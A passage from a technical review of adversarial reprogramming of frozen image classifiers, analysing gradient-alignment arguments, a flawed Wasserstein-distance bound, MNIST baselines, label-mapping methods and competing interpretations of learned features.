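A linear network shows how the gradients can agree strongly without being of much use. (This argument is not in either paper.) Let u_k be the list of weights that connect the border to label k. The gradient for digit i is

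g_i = Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik) u_k

where p_ik is the probability the network gives label k, and y_ik is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The average over all digits is

g = Σ_k (p̄_k − q_k) u_k

Here p̄_k is the average probability of label k, and q_k is the share of digits for which k is correct. The average gradient therefore depends only on how much the network overuses or underuses each label, not on whether it assigns the labels to the right digits.

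Suppose the ten digits are equally common and the network is nearly certain that every image is a 1. If the entries of the u_k are independent draws from a bell curve, r is about 0.75. Training the border with this gradient can even out the label probabilities. If the other nine labels started with a probability of 0.001 each, evening them out would lower the average loss from 6.2 to 2.3. But a network that gives every label a probability of 0.1 for every image is no more accurate than chance, and in a linear network the border cannot change how the scores depend on the digit.

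This fits the networks trained on Chinese digits. Both scored 9.9% on MNIST before reprogramming, about what they would score by giving every digit the same label. If they were doing that, their gradients could align almost perfectly in the direction that reduces that label's score.

The same formula could explain why the untrained networks had low alignment. They too gave most digits the same label, but if their logits were nearly equal, each label had a probability of about 0.1. In that case p̄_k and q_k nearly match, the average gradient nearly vanishes, and r should be about 0.03 for 1,000 digits. The measured values were 0.04 to 0.07. However, real networks are not linear, and Zheng and colleagues did not publish the average probabilities, which would show directly whether this happened.

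### A bound based on distance

Yang and colleagues took networks that recognise spoken words and reprogrammed them to classify time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeat recordings or sensor readings. Most of the networks had learned from about 100,000 recordings, each about a second long, of 35 words. The program was a list of around 16,000 numbers added to the parts of the input that the time series did not occupy.

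On 30 standard datasets, the best of these networks averaged 89.4%. The best published results for the same datasets, which came from several different methods, averaged 88.0%. Fine-tuning the same network gave only 57.6%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small training sets.

They also proposed a theorem to explain when reprogramming succeeds. It measures the error on an input x with answer y as ‖f(x) − y‖, the ordinary distance between two lists of K numbers, where K is the number of source labels. The list f(x) holds the network's probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct label and 0 everywhere else. The error is 0 if the network is certain and right, and √2, or about 1.41, if it is certain and wrong. The theorem states that, on average,

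target error ≤ source error + 2√K · W₁

W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the logits for the source data and the logits for the reprogrammed target data. It is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. If the source logits are 0 and 4 and the target logits are 1 and 6, the average is smallest when 0 moves to 1 and 4 moves to 6. These distances are 1 and 2, so W₁ = 1.5.

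The theorem assumes that each target label corresponds to one source label, although in the experiments each target label corresponded to at least three words. It also assumes that the program is the best possible one for the target task and that the source and target examples are drawn independently. Based on the bound, *Model Reprogramming* (2022) recommends choosing a source network with a low error on its own task and looking for a close match between the two sets of representations.

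### Problems with the bound

The Wasserstein distance ignores labels, so it can be zero even when every answer is wrong. For example, suppose a network tells cats from dogs perfectly and ignores the border of the image. The target images are the same photographs, labeled 0 for dogs and 1 for cats, but the label mapping sends "cat" to 0 and "dog" to 1. The source error is practically zero, and W₁ is zero because the two sets of logits are identical, so according to the theorem the target error should be practically zero. But the network gets every image wrong, and no border can help because the network ignores it.

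This is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The mistake is in the proof, where Yang and colleagues first claim that if x and x′ are independent draws from two datasets, the average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ is at most 2√K · W₁. But two random draws can differ even when the datasets are identical. If half the inputs produce (1, 0) and half produce (0, 1), the outputs for two draws differ by √2 half the time, so the average distance is about 0.71, but W₁ is zero.

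Standard theory for moving a classifier between datasets includes a term for this kind of conflict. *Unsupervised Adversarial Domain Adaptation Based On The Wasserstein Distance* (2019) describes a bound with three terms: the source error, a distance between the two datasets, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. In the example with cats and dogs, the third term is large because no classifier can give the same photograph two opposite answers. Work on domain adaptation usually assumes that this term is small, since the two tasks share their labels, but that assumption is unjustified in reprogramming, where a tench stands for a zero.

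The bound would also be too loose to explain the results even if it were correct. For their best network, Yang and colleagues report a source loss of 0.17 and an average distance of 1.83. With K = 35, the right-hand side is

0.17 + 2√35 × 1.83 ≈ 22

The error can never exceed 1.41, so a limit of 22 rules nothing out. The distance would have to be below about 0.1 before the bound excluded any result at all. (The 1.83 is itself an approximation, which Yang and colleagues computed by projecting the logits onto 1,000 random lines.)

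### Does the distance still track accuracy?

The distance can still be a useful guide, even though it comes from a faulty theorem. Yang and colleagues compared seven networks that recognise spoken words, and ranking them by this distance gives the correct order.

| Network | Source loss | Distance after reprogramming | Average accuracy on 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 0.171 | 1.83 | 89.4% |
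| Attention network with U-Net | 0.173 | 1.87 | 87.4% |
| ResNet | 0.179 | 1.89 | 87.0% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.176 | 1.90 | 86.2% |
| VGGish | 0.195 | 4.72 | 67.0% |
| VGGish, first trained on other sounds | 0.198 | 4.96 | 62.8% |
| OpenL3 | 0.215 | 5.31 | 60.3% |

The ordering is impressive, but the networks form two groups, four with a small distance and three with a large one. Any other difference between the groups would order them nearly as well. Source loss gives the same order except for one swapped pair, and it can be measured before anyone optimises a program.

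The distance also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles the distance but leaves every top-scoring label unchanged. The three worst networks might therefore have large distances partly because their logits are large, a possibility Yang and colleagues did not check. They also measured the distance after reprogramming, so Englert and Lazić's objection to the final gradient alignment applies here too. On one dataset, Yang and colleagues tracked the distance during optimisation, and it fell along with the test loss. This does not show that a smaller distance causes better classification.

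A second comparison varied the source data. With the attention network, accuracy was highest (89.4%) after training on spoken words and lowest (80.7%) after training on AudioSet, which has about two million clips and 527 labels. Training on only 2,000 environmental sounds with 50 labels gave 84.5%. Sources that gave higher accuracy again had smaller distances, averaged over several networks. These results count against the idea, suggested by the comparison of ImageNet with digit datasets, that a broader source task is always better. Yang and colleagues suspect that clip length matters. The spoken words last one second, like the short time series, while clips from the other sources last five or ten seconds.

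### Newer theories and a possible test

Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, derive a bound that does take labels into account. It applies to the error that would remain even with unlimited target data and has three terms. The first is how often a target image's correct label differs from the one that the label mapping assigns to the reprogrammed image's correct source label. The second is the network's error on source data after relabelling, and the third is how much that error changes on reprogrammed data. In the example with cats and dogs, the first term is 100%, so the bound correctly allows for total failure.

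The first term is hard to define for MNIST digits, because a digit in a coloured frame has no correct ImageNet label. Ye and colleagues also point out that a small value of the bound guarantees that a good program exists, but a large value does not rule one out.

They also divide the remaining error exactly into two parts, which is more useful for diagnosis. If a border makes the network call both zeros and ones "tench", no label mapping can separate them. If zeros come out as "hen" but the mapping assigns "hen" to 7, a better mapping fixes the error. The reprogrammed digits therefore don't need to resemble photographs, as long as the network's outputs distinguish the digits. But measuring these two parts requires a program, so they help explain a failure after it happens.

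Ye and colleagues illustrated this by reprogramming two networks trained on upright MNIST digits to tell odd digits from even ones in images rotated by 90 degrees. The program could only choose one of four rotations, and the label mapping could assign each of the ten outputs to "odd" or "even". With 50 training examples, the search found the right rotation, and the two networks had error rates of 0.98% and 0.58%. When they restricted the rotation or the mapping, error rates stayed between 33% and 44% even with 3,200 examples. Untrained networks with the full set of choices had error rates of 44% and 51%. The trained networks could already classify upright digits, so the program only had to rotate the images, which is much easier than making a network trained on photographs read digits.

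Another theorem in the same paper bounds how much worse a learned program can be than the best possible one, given the number of training examples. For an ImageNet-sized border with 265,851 adjustable numbers and 60,000 digits, the bound is about 100 even for a linear network, on a scale where 1 means every answer is wrong. Like the bound in *Voice2Series*, it is far too loose to explain the MNIST results, where training and test accuracy differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

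*When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?* (2024) uses likelihood to examine when a border is a better choice than a new linear last layer. An answer would help someone choose between the two, but a border could be the better choice and still be inaccurate.

*You Only Reprogram Once* suggests a more direct test. It shows that the frozen network's responses hold much of the structure of a new task before anyone has optimised a program. The method describes each target class by its average response and measures how much responses vary within classes. One could do the same with digits on a plain grey background and use the resulting classifier's accuracy to predict how well a border will work.

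Such a test would not depend on the arbitrary label mapping, unlike the "domain alignment" that Zheng and colleagues measured. It could still be wrong in either direction, because a border might bring out differences that a grey background leaves hidden, or might fail to steer existing differences to ten fixed labels. The fourteen combinations would be a good place to try it, because the initial gradient alignment has already failed on the two networks trained on Chinese digits.

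## How much of the success comes from the digits being easy and from how the output is read?

MNIST is so easy that much simpler classifiers do about as well as these networks, which learned from photographs and get 95.0 to 97.5% of the digits right. Those classifiers are a fairer comparison than guessing, which would get 10% right. Accuracy also depends on the label mapping, since a better mapping can fix wrong answers without any change to the network or the program.

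### Simple classifiers on MNIST

The simplest baseline is a linear classifier on raw pixels. It computes a weighted sum of the 784 pixels for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the largest sum. It has 7,850 adjustable numbers, made up of 7,840 weights and ten biases. LeCun (2006) gives, in a set of slides, an error rate of 12.0% for such a classifier, or 8.4% if the digits are straightened first.

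In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) ran many standard classifiers on MNIST for comparison with their own dataset of clothes, averaging each result over five runs. Their logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss, did better than LeCun's. They also tried support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. For ten digits, the linear version uses 45 boundaries, one for each pair of digits, and chooses the digit with the most votes. Kernel versions compare images nonlinearly, so their boundaries can curve.

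The table combines their results with LeCun's and with one from *Oracle-MNIST* (2022), which tested random forests, large collections of decision trees that vote.

| Classifier | Adjustable numbers | MNIST test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (LeCun) | 7,850 | 88.0% |
| Logistic regression | 7,850 | 91–92% |
| Linear support vector machine | 35,325 | 92.9% |
| Fully connected network, 10 hidden units | 7,960 | 93–94% |
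| Nearest neighbours | none, but it stores all 60,000 images | 94–96% |
| Random forest | – | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | – | 97.3% |
| Fully connected network, 100 hidden units | 79,510 | 97–98% |
| Support vector machine, polynomial kernel | – | 97.8% |
| Convolutional network (LeCun) | 60,000 | 99.2% |
| Six reprogrammed ImageNet networks, 2018 | 265,851 | 95.0–97.5% |

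The six networks that Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed fall roughly between nearest neighbours and a fully connected network with 100 hidden units in accuracy. The best of them, Inception V3, makes about three times as many errors as LeCun's small convolutional network.

The Gaussian kernel's 97.3% in the table is also roughly what a very large set of random features could reach. Random features are fixed nonlinear functions of the pixels with random weights, such as cos(w·x + b), and training adjusts only a linear layer on top of them. As the number of features grows, comparing two images by their features becomes equivalent to comparing them with the Gaussian kernel. So a trained last layer can read MNIST well even if the network's frozen layers have learned nothing. The 2018 experiments were harder in this respect because they had no trained last layer.

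Of these classifiers, only the convolutional network uses the positions of the pixels. A decision tree, for example, tests one pixel at a time. Scrambling all the images in the same way therefore doesn't change the expected accuracy of the non-convolutional classifiers. A classifier can reach about 97% accuracy on MNIST without using shape, which makes the reprogrammed networks' success on scrambled digits less surprising.

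### Which results beat a linear classifier?

All six of the 2018 networks beat the linear classifiers by at least two percentage points. With 10,000 test images, chance typically shifts an accuracy in this range by only about 0.2 points, so it does not explain the advantage.

Other reprogramming results barely match a linear classifier. Zheng and colleagues reprogrammed an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and EfficientNet, which classified 90.1% and 90.6% of digits correctly, and most of Englert and Lazić's normalised untrained networks also scored around 90%. Zheng and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images, so chance typically shifts their results by 0.9 points, and the true accuracies could equally well be slightly above or slightly below that of logistic regression. They also optimised each program on 5,000 images, and a linear classifier would probably do somewhat worse trained on that many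 than on all 60,000.

Whether a result beats a linear classifier matters because a network computes a linear function of the digit's pixels as long as its activation pattern (including which inputs win at each max-pooling step) stays the same. If a border fixed one pattern for all digits, the reprogrammed network would be an ordinary linear classifier, and the linear classifiers in the table all score below 93%. To reach 95% or more, the pattern almost certainly has to change from digit to digit, but one well-chosen pattern could be enough for 90%.

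The program has 34 times as many adjustable numbers as the linear classifier, but these counts are a poor measure of what each can do. Each weight in the linear classifier multiplies a pixel of the digit directly, while the program affects how the digit is processed only through the frozen layers. The smallest border that Zheng and colleagues tried had more adjustable numbers (9,936) than the linear classifier, yet AlexNet read only 76.5% of digits correctly with it. The counts also leave out the frozen weights, which account for most of the computation.

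### From 1,000 scores to ten answers

A label mapping has to turn the network's response into an answer. One formula covers most of the mappings in use:

score(c) = ω_1c z_1 + … + ω_1000,c z_1000 + b_c

Here z_k is the logit for source label k, ω_kc is the weight of that label in the score for target class c, and b_c is a constant. In the fixed mapping of 2018, ω_kc is 1 if label k stands for digit c and 0 otherwise, and every b_c is 0. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022) also uses an arbitrary fixed mapping but discards the unassigned outputs when it computes the loss.

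Other mappings depend on what the network does with the target images. Suppose that it gives 100 zeros and 100 ones these top-scoring labels:

| | Hen | Clock | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Ones | 60 | 5 | 35 |

A fixed mapping with tench for 0 and hen for 1 gets 60 of the 200 images right, if "clock" counts as an error. A frequency-based mapping chooses labels that the network outputs often. Here it would match 0 with hen and 1 with tench, and get 105 right. Since the program changes which labels the network outputs, the iterative mapping in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (2022) repeats the frequency count at the start of every pass through the training images.

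Both of these give each digit only one label. *From Visual Prompt Learning to Zero-Shot Transfer* (2023) lets several source labels stand for the same class. If "clock" also stood for 0, the number of correct answers would rise to 135.

*Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2024) replaces the zeros and ones in ω with values based on conditional probabilities, and updates them as the program changes. In its example, an image labelled "hen" has a 54% chance of being the digit 0, while an image labelled "tench" is certain to be the digit 1. An extended version also uses the probabilities of several high-scoring labels.

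No rule that uses only the top label can get more than 135 of these images right, because "hen" is the top label for 70 zeros and 60 ones. But those 60 images of ones might have higher scores for "tench" than the 70 images of zeros do. A learned linear mapping can use such differences, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights ω and constants b together with the program. For ten classes, the mapping adds 10,010 adjustable numbers.

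### How much the mapping matters

*You Only Reprogram Once*, a September 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues, lists results for these mappings on twelve tasks. It takes the figures from Cai and colleagues, who optimised a border around each image for 200 passes. The next table gives the average accuracy of ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, and its accuracy on four of the tasks. SVHN contains small colour photographs of house-number digits, Oxford Pets covers breeds of cats and dogs, and Flowers102 covers 102 kinds of flower.

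| Label mapping | Average of 12 tasks | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Oxford Pets | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, random | 27.2% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Frequency-based | 37.2% | 73.1% | 65.7% | 62.9% | 20.0% |
| Iterative | 40.6% | 75.2% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 27.9% |
| Bayesian | 45.3% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 69.8% | 44.4% |
| Bayesian, several top labels | 46.7% | 74.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% | 50.1% |
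| Learned linear | 56.3% | 82.1% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 76.7% |

On average, accuracy more than doubles from the fixed mapping to the learned one. The largest gain is on Oxford Pets, where the frequency-based mapping adds 53.6 points. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* notes that this dataset shares many labels with ImageNet, such as "beagle" and "boxer". The network could already recognize these breeds, but a random mapping usually paired their ImageNet labels with the wrong Oxford Pets labels.

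The mapping matters much less on SVHN and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes. On SVHN, the best count-based mapping is only 1.7 points better than the fixed one. With so few classes, gradient descent can apparently find a border that steers the images to whichever ten labels were chosen. The same probably holds for MNIST, where the 2018 networks reached at least 95% with a fixed mapping, so a better mapping could add at most five points.

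A learned linear mapping makes reprogramming much more like feature extraction, the method that trains a new last layer. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 logits as weighted sums of 512 numbers, so any weighted sum of the logits is also a weighted sum of those 512 numbers. Unless the last layer is degenerate, the mapping can produce every weighted sum of them. Learning the mapping for a fixed program therefore amounts to training a new last layer. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization*, derive a similar result for CLIP, a network that matches images with text. With a given program and a linear mapping, classification reduces to a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen image features.

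### Reading the response without training a program

If the mapping can do so much, the program may be unnecessary for some tasks. To test this, Li and colleagues left the program at its starting value and fitted only a linear mapping to the full response. Their method is a form of linear discriminant analysis. It treats the responses to each class as a bell-shaped cloud around the class's average response μ_c, and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape. The score for class c is

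g_c(z) = z·Σ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the logits vary within a class and how they vary together, and π_c is the share of training images in class c. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to logits that vary little within a class. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by 1 on the first logit and by 0.5 on the second. If the logits are uncorrelated within each class and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the weights are 1/2² = 0.25 and 0.5/0.5² = 2. The second logit gets eight times the weight, even though the averages differ less on it.

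A covariance matrix for 1,000 logits has 500,500 separate entries, which are hard to estimate from a small training set. Li and colleagues therefore blend it with a simpler matrix that treats all the logits as uncorrelated and equally variable, and choose the proportions using held-out images. The calculation needs only running totals, so the network processes each training image only once.

This one-pass method averaged 68.6% on the twelve tasks with ResNet-18, compared with 56.3% for a trained program and a learned linear mapping. With ResNeXt-101, a larger network trained on Instagram pictures, the averages were 78.2% and 71.9%.

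However, this comparison is unfair to the trained programs. Li and colleagues enlarged small images to 192 pixels and surrounded them with a 16-pixel border, while the copied baselines left them at their original size inside a much wider border. Two other comparisons in the paper avoid this difference. In one, the one-pass method also leaves images at their original size. In the other, all methods enlarge the image to fill the input, with the trained program laid over it.

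| Network and program | Image size | Average, one pass | Average, trained program | SVHN, one pass | SVHN, trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, border | different | 68.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% | 82.1% |
| ResNeXt-101, border | different | 78.2% | 71.9% | 56.5% | 85.7% |
| ResNet-18, border | original for both | 54.7% | 56.3% | 50.8% | 82.1% |
| ResNeXt-101, border | original for both | 67.4% | 71.9% | 52.4% | 85.7% |
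| ResNet-18, overlay | enlarged for both | 69.1% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 83.7% |

When both methods use images at their original size, the trained program is better on average. Much of the one-pass method's advantage in the first two rows therefore comes from enlarging the images. In the overlay comparison, where both methods use enlarged images, the one-pass method still leads by 8.3 points and does better on ten of the twelve tasks.

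Even that lead doesn't show that programs are useless. Training a program together with a linear mapping could match the one-pass result by leaving the program blank and using the same mapping. Since it did worse, the joint training must have ended in a worse solution. Overfitting is one likely reason. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, Li and colleagues found that further training of the program lowered the training loss without improving accuracy on held-out images.

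They also trained the program for 20 more passes, starting from the one-pass mapping and gradually updating it. This raised average accuracy over 14 tasks by 0.6 points for ResNet-18 with a border, 1.1 for ResNeXt-101 with a border, and 2.4 for ResNet-18 with an overlay. Most tasks gained little or nothing, because the frozen classifier's response already contained nearly all the information the program could help extract.

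### The exception of street-view digits

In every row of the table, the trained program is 10 to 33 points more accurate on SVHN digits than the one-pass method. That comparison uses copied baselines, but Li and colleagues also froze the one-pass mapping and trained only the program, changing nothing else about the network or how its output is read. SVHN accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.0% for ResNet-18 with a border, from 56.5% to 63.3% for ResNeXt-101 with a border, and from 60.6% to 83.4% for ResNet-18 with an overlay.

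The overlay may help more because, like Englert and Lazić's blend, it covers the digit itself. A wide border can also have a large effect. With the images at their original size, 20 passes of training, this time with updates to the mapping, raised SVHN accuracy from 50.8% to 72.9% on ResNet-18 and from 52.4% to 81.2% on ResNeXt-101. This is the closest of these experiments to the 2018 setup, where a small digit sits in the middle of a large border.

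Li and colleagues attribute the exception to the difference between house numbers and the objects that the networks learned to recognise. If the responses to threes and eights overlap too much, no linear mapping can separate them, but a program can change the responses. On this account, programs matter most when the target images are unlike the source photographs. Overlay results on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, also fit this explanation, since training the program and mapping raised accuracy from 75.9% to 84.5%.

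But SVHN differs from the other tasks in more than its distance from ImageNet. Its images are only 32 pixels wide and often include parts of neighbouring digits. They are also photographs, so their subject is unfamiliar rather than the type of image. Satellite images are unfamiliar too, yet the one-pass method on ResNet-18 correctly classified 92.8% of those in EuroSAT, a land-use dataset. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues instead attribute the problem to a difference between the source and target labels. The SVHN results can't show which explanation is right, because both its images and its labels are far from ImageNet's.

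Image size may matter too. With images at their original size, a trained program also beat the one-pass method on CIFAR-10, by 11.4 points on ResNet-18 and 9.8 on ResNeXt-101. Unfamiliar subjects can't explain this advantage, because CIFAR-10's subjects are like ImageNet's. A tiny picture on a large canvas may produce a weak response that a program can strengthen. The MNIST digits in the 2018 experiments were both small and unfamiliar, so either explanation could apply to them.

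Li and colleagues did not test MNIST, and their comparison appears to be missing from other work on visual prompts. *Multi-Scale Visual Prompting for Lightweight Small-Image Classification* (2025) does use MNIST, but it trains the network together with the prompt, so it cannot show what a frozen network does.

The missing measurement is the accuracy of a learned linear mapping on MNIST digits in a plain grey border. An accuracy of 97% would mean that the network already distinguishes the digits and the program mainly has to match them to the ten chosen labels. If the accuracy were only 80%, the program would also have to create some of the differences between the network's responses.

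## What does it show about the features image classifiers learn?

A feature is a number that a network computes from an image, such as the output of one hidden unit. Inception V3 learned its features from photographs, but with the right border around a digit, it can use them to read the digit. What this implies about the features depends on how the border works, and there are three main interpretations.

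On the selection reading, the features are general-purpose detectors of edges, curves and textures, and the border selects the ones that help with digits. On the expansion reading, the network turns its input into thousands of varied nonlinear functions of the pixels. Any large collection of such functions would work, so it doesn't matter what they detect in photographs. On the perturbation reading, the border is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images because it shifts the input in directions to which the classifier is unusually sensitive.

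| | Selection | Expansion | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units that matter for digits | Detectors of simple shapes and contrasts | Almost any large, varied set | Units that small changes in the pixels affect most |
| Random weights of a suitable size | Much worse than trained weights | About as good | Good only if the random network has equally sensitive directions |
| Training against small perturbations | Little effect | Little effect | Makes reprogramming harder |
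| The same program on another network | Works partly, if the networks share detectors | Fails | Works partly, mainly on similar designs |

These interpretations can also be combined. For example, general filters in the early layers could supply the information about the digit, while the border keeps the scores of the 990 unused labels low, as a perturbation would.

### How general are the learned features?

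The best evidence for general-purpose features comes from transfer learning. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski and colleagues (2014) measured how general each layer of an eight-layer ImageNet classifier is. They split the 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained one network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, added layers with random weights on top, and trained only the added layers on B. If the combined network is as accurate on B as a network trained entirely on B, the copied layers are as useful for B as for A.

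The first two layers passed this test almost perfectly. Deeper layers did worse, and when all seven layers below the output came from A, accuracy was about 8 percentage points below the 62.5% of the network trained on B. The loss was larger when the two halves had less in common, reaching 25 points when one half contained man-made things and the other natural things.

Specialisation caused only part of the loss. Yosinski and colleagues also froze the early layers of network B and retrained the later ones on the same data as before. Accuracy still fell when they split the network in the middle, especially after layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in the original training, and the new layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. A program avoids this problem because it keeps all the original layers together.

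But a program also has to use the late layers, which this experiment replaces. General filters near the input could explain why the network responds differently to a 3 and an 8, but not how that difference reaches the outputs for "tiger shark" and "hen", the labels that stand for those digits. The signal has to pass through the layers most specific to photographs, so these would have to be useful for digits too. The experiment didn't include digits, but it shows that late layers keep some of their value for other kinds of photograph, since layers from the dissimilar half still did better than random ones.

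The success with scrambled digits also makes the selection reading less convincing. Edge filters may still help classify scrambled digits by responding to contrast, but in that case "edge detector" describes their role poorly.

### Does it matter what the features detect?

The expansion reading can explain the results with scrambled digits, and the untrained networks that classify about 90% of MNIST digits correctly support it. Random weights detect nothing in particular, so in those networks the border must have used features with no photographic meaning.

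Yosinski and colleagues got much worse results with random weights. They froze random filters in the first few layers and trained the rest of the network on half of ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. These networks had an advantage over a reprogrammed one because all their later layers could learn, but sorting photographs into hundreds of categories is much harder than reading digits.

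They avoided concluding that random features are useless. The training loss of the network with three random layers never converged, and different settings might have fixed this. Jarrett and colleagues had found in 2009 that random filters did almost as well as learned ones in networks with two or three layers, on a smaller set of photographs. The failure could therefore be due to scaling, as with the untrained networks of 2018.

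Even if random features are good enough for MNIST, a border on a trained network may use that network's features differently from how a border on an untrained network uses random ones. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the programs for untrained networks looked different from those for trained ones, which hints that the optimisation exploited something different in the two kinds of network. However, the programs failed on most of the untrained networks, and that failure alone could explain why they looked different.

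### Is the program a universal perturbation?

Zheng and colleagues describe a program as a universal perturbation. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues studied faint patterns of this kind that make a network mislabel most photographs. They identified the label that most images in each category received after the change. For many categories, it was one of the same few "dominant labels", although the method did not target particular labels. They hypothesize that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so changing an image in any of many directions moves it into one of them.

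Dominant labels seem to matter little for reprogramming. If they mattered more, digits should be easier to steer to them than to arbitrary labels, but the frequency-based mapping had only a small effect on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that small changes can have such large effects because standard datasets contain many "non-robust features", patterns that are highly predictive but brittle and make no sense to people. They define these features for a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the images x is at least some positive number ρ. It is robustly useful if the average is still at least some γ after the worst permitted small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0.

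Suppose every photograph of a cat contains a faint striped pattern with a strength of 0.01, and every photograph of a dog contains the same pattern with a strength of −0.01. A classifier could tell cats from dogs perfectly by measuring the stripes. But changing each pixel by 0.02 can reverse the pattern, and a person would see no difference.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly until a classifier put them in a different class, then labelled them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes their conclusion, reports that networks trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs well. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*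 (2020) describes the reverse experiment, in which removing non-robust features from the training images made networks less vulnerable but less accurate.

This could explain how a border with no fish in it raises the score for "goldfish", but not how the network sorts the digits. In the experiment with altered photographs, each alteration suited the image's new label. A program is the same for every digit, so it can't add goldfish features to images of 1 and tench features to images of 0.

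Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, measured how much an image and a pattern each contribute when added together. They ran the network on each one separately and on their sum, then computed the correlation between all the logits for the sum and those for each input. A correlation of 1 means one set of logits is an exact rising linear function of the other, and 0 means there is no linear relation. When they added two photographs, for example, the logits for the sum had a correlation of 0.19 with those for the first and 0.88 with those for the second, and the network gave the sum the second photograph's label, "wood rabbit".

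They checked the method on 1,000 pairs of photographs with VGG19, an older ImageNet classifier. In 445 pairs, the sum kept the label of one of the two, and the photograph with the higher correlation supplied that label 96% of the time. Then they added a universal perturbation that steers images to "sea lion". The sum's logits correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain dominant features and that images behave like noise to them. (Their main plots show a single photograph.)

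If the digit acted only as noise, every digit would get the same label, as with the "toaster" patch, so a program can't work in quite this way. Zhang and colleagues studied perturbations made for one particular image. They found that the classifier's response to such a perturbation alone was almost unrelated to its response to the image and perturbation together, and that the perturbation formed features of the new class only in combination with its image. A program is the same for every image, like the patch, but it has to work in combination with the digit it surrounds, like a perturbation made for one image.

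Their measure would also need a correction before anyone applied it to digits. Suppose that a border on its own gives each of the ten chosen labels a logit of 12, while the other 990 logits are scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Adding a digit raises the correct label's logit by 1 and changes nothing else. The correlation between the response to the border and the response to border and digit together is 0.9998, which makes the border seem to determine everything, even though the digit alone determines which label has the highest logit. It would be better to subtract the response to the empty border and measure how the remainder varies between digits.

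Under the perturbation reading, training against small perturbations should also make a network harder to reprogram. Elsayed and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception V3 was no harder to reprogram, but its training may have left most of the non-robust features in place. Removing them usually lowers accuracy on photographs, and this network was about as accurate as the standard one. A border can also use the full range of pixel values, so reprogramming doesn't require features that change under small perturbations.

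Fainter programs are a better test of which features a classifier has learned. Elsayed and colleagues limited a program's values to a small percentage of the pixel range, and Inception V3 could still read digits, though less accurately. Because the values were so small, the program probably had to rely on directions to which the network is sensitive. Trying the same faint programs on a network trained against much stronger attacks would show whether they require non-robust features.

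### What does a "goldfish" unit detect?

The classifier's "goldfish" output, which stood for the digit 1 in the 2018 experiment, gives a high score to both a photograph of a goldfish and a bordered image of a 1. It computes the same function for both images.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the score is

2 × (orange) + 2 × (fins) − 3

where each feature is between 0 and 1 in every photograph. The score is 1 if both features are fully present and −1 if only one is, so on photographs a positive score requires both. Now take an artificial image that raises "orange" to 2 and has no fins. Its score is also 1. Training on photographs gave the network no reason to avoid this, because no photograph has such a value.

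The name "goldfish" therefore describes how the unit behaves on photographs. The description is good there, since the network classifies most photographs correctly, but it doesn't cover what the unit will do with other inputs. The weights determine the score for every possible grid of pixels, and the network was trained on only a tiny fraction of them.

The name may still capture something in the bordered digit. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses experiments in which people saw images made by two methods of generating adversarial examples. They agreed with the machine's labels well above chance, so a label that seems absurd can reflect a likeness that people also notice. A similar experiment could ask people whether "goldfish" or "tench" better fits each bordered digit. Since the border is identical, they could only go by the digit, and a 1 is not obviously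 more like a goldfish than a 0 is.

Researchers often interpret a hidden unit by naming it after the photographs that activate it most. Such a name is best justified for an output unit, which was trained to respond to up to 1,300 pictures of its category. A hidden unit has no assigned category, and its name is usually based on a handful of pictures. If an output unit's name is unreliable for images other than photographs, there is less reason to trust a hidden unit's name for those images.

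The names researchers give to features can still help explain how a network classifies photographs, which is their usual purpose. To rely on a name for another kind of input, researchers would have to check it on that kind of input. A weak response can be a sign that a name doesn't apply, but this wouldn't help with a reprogrammed network, because the border around the digit raises the score for "goldfish" above those of the other 999 classes.

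### What changes inside an adapted network?

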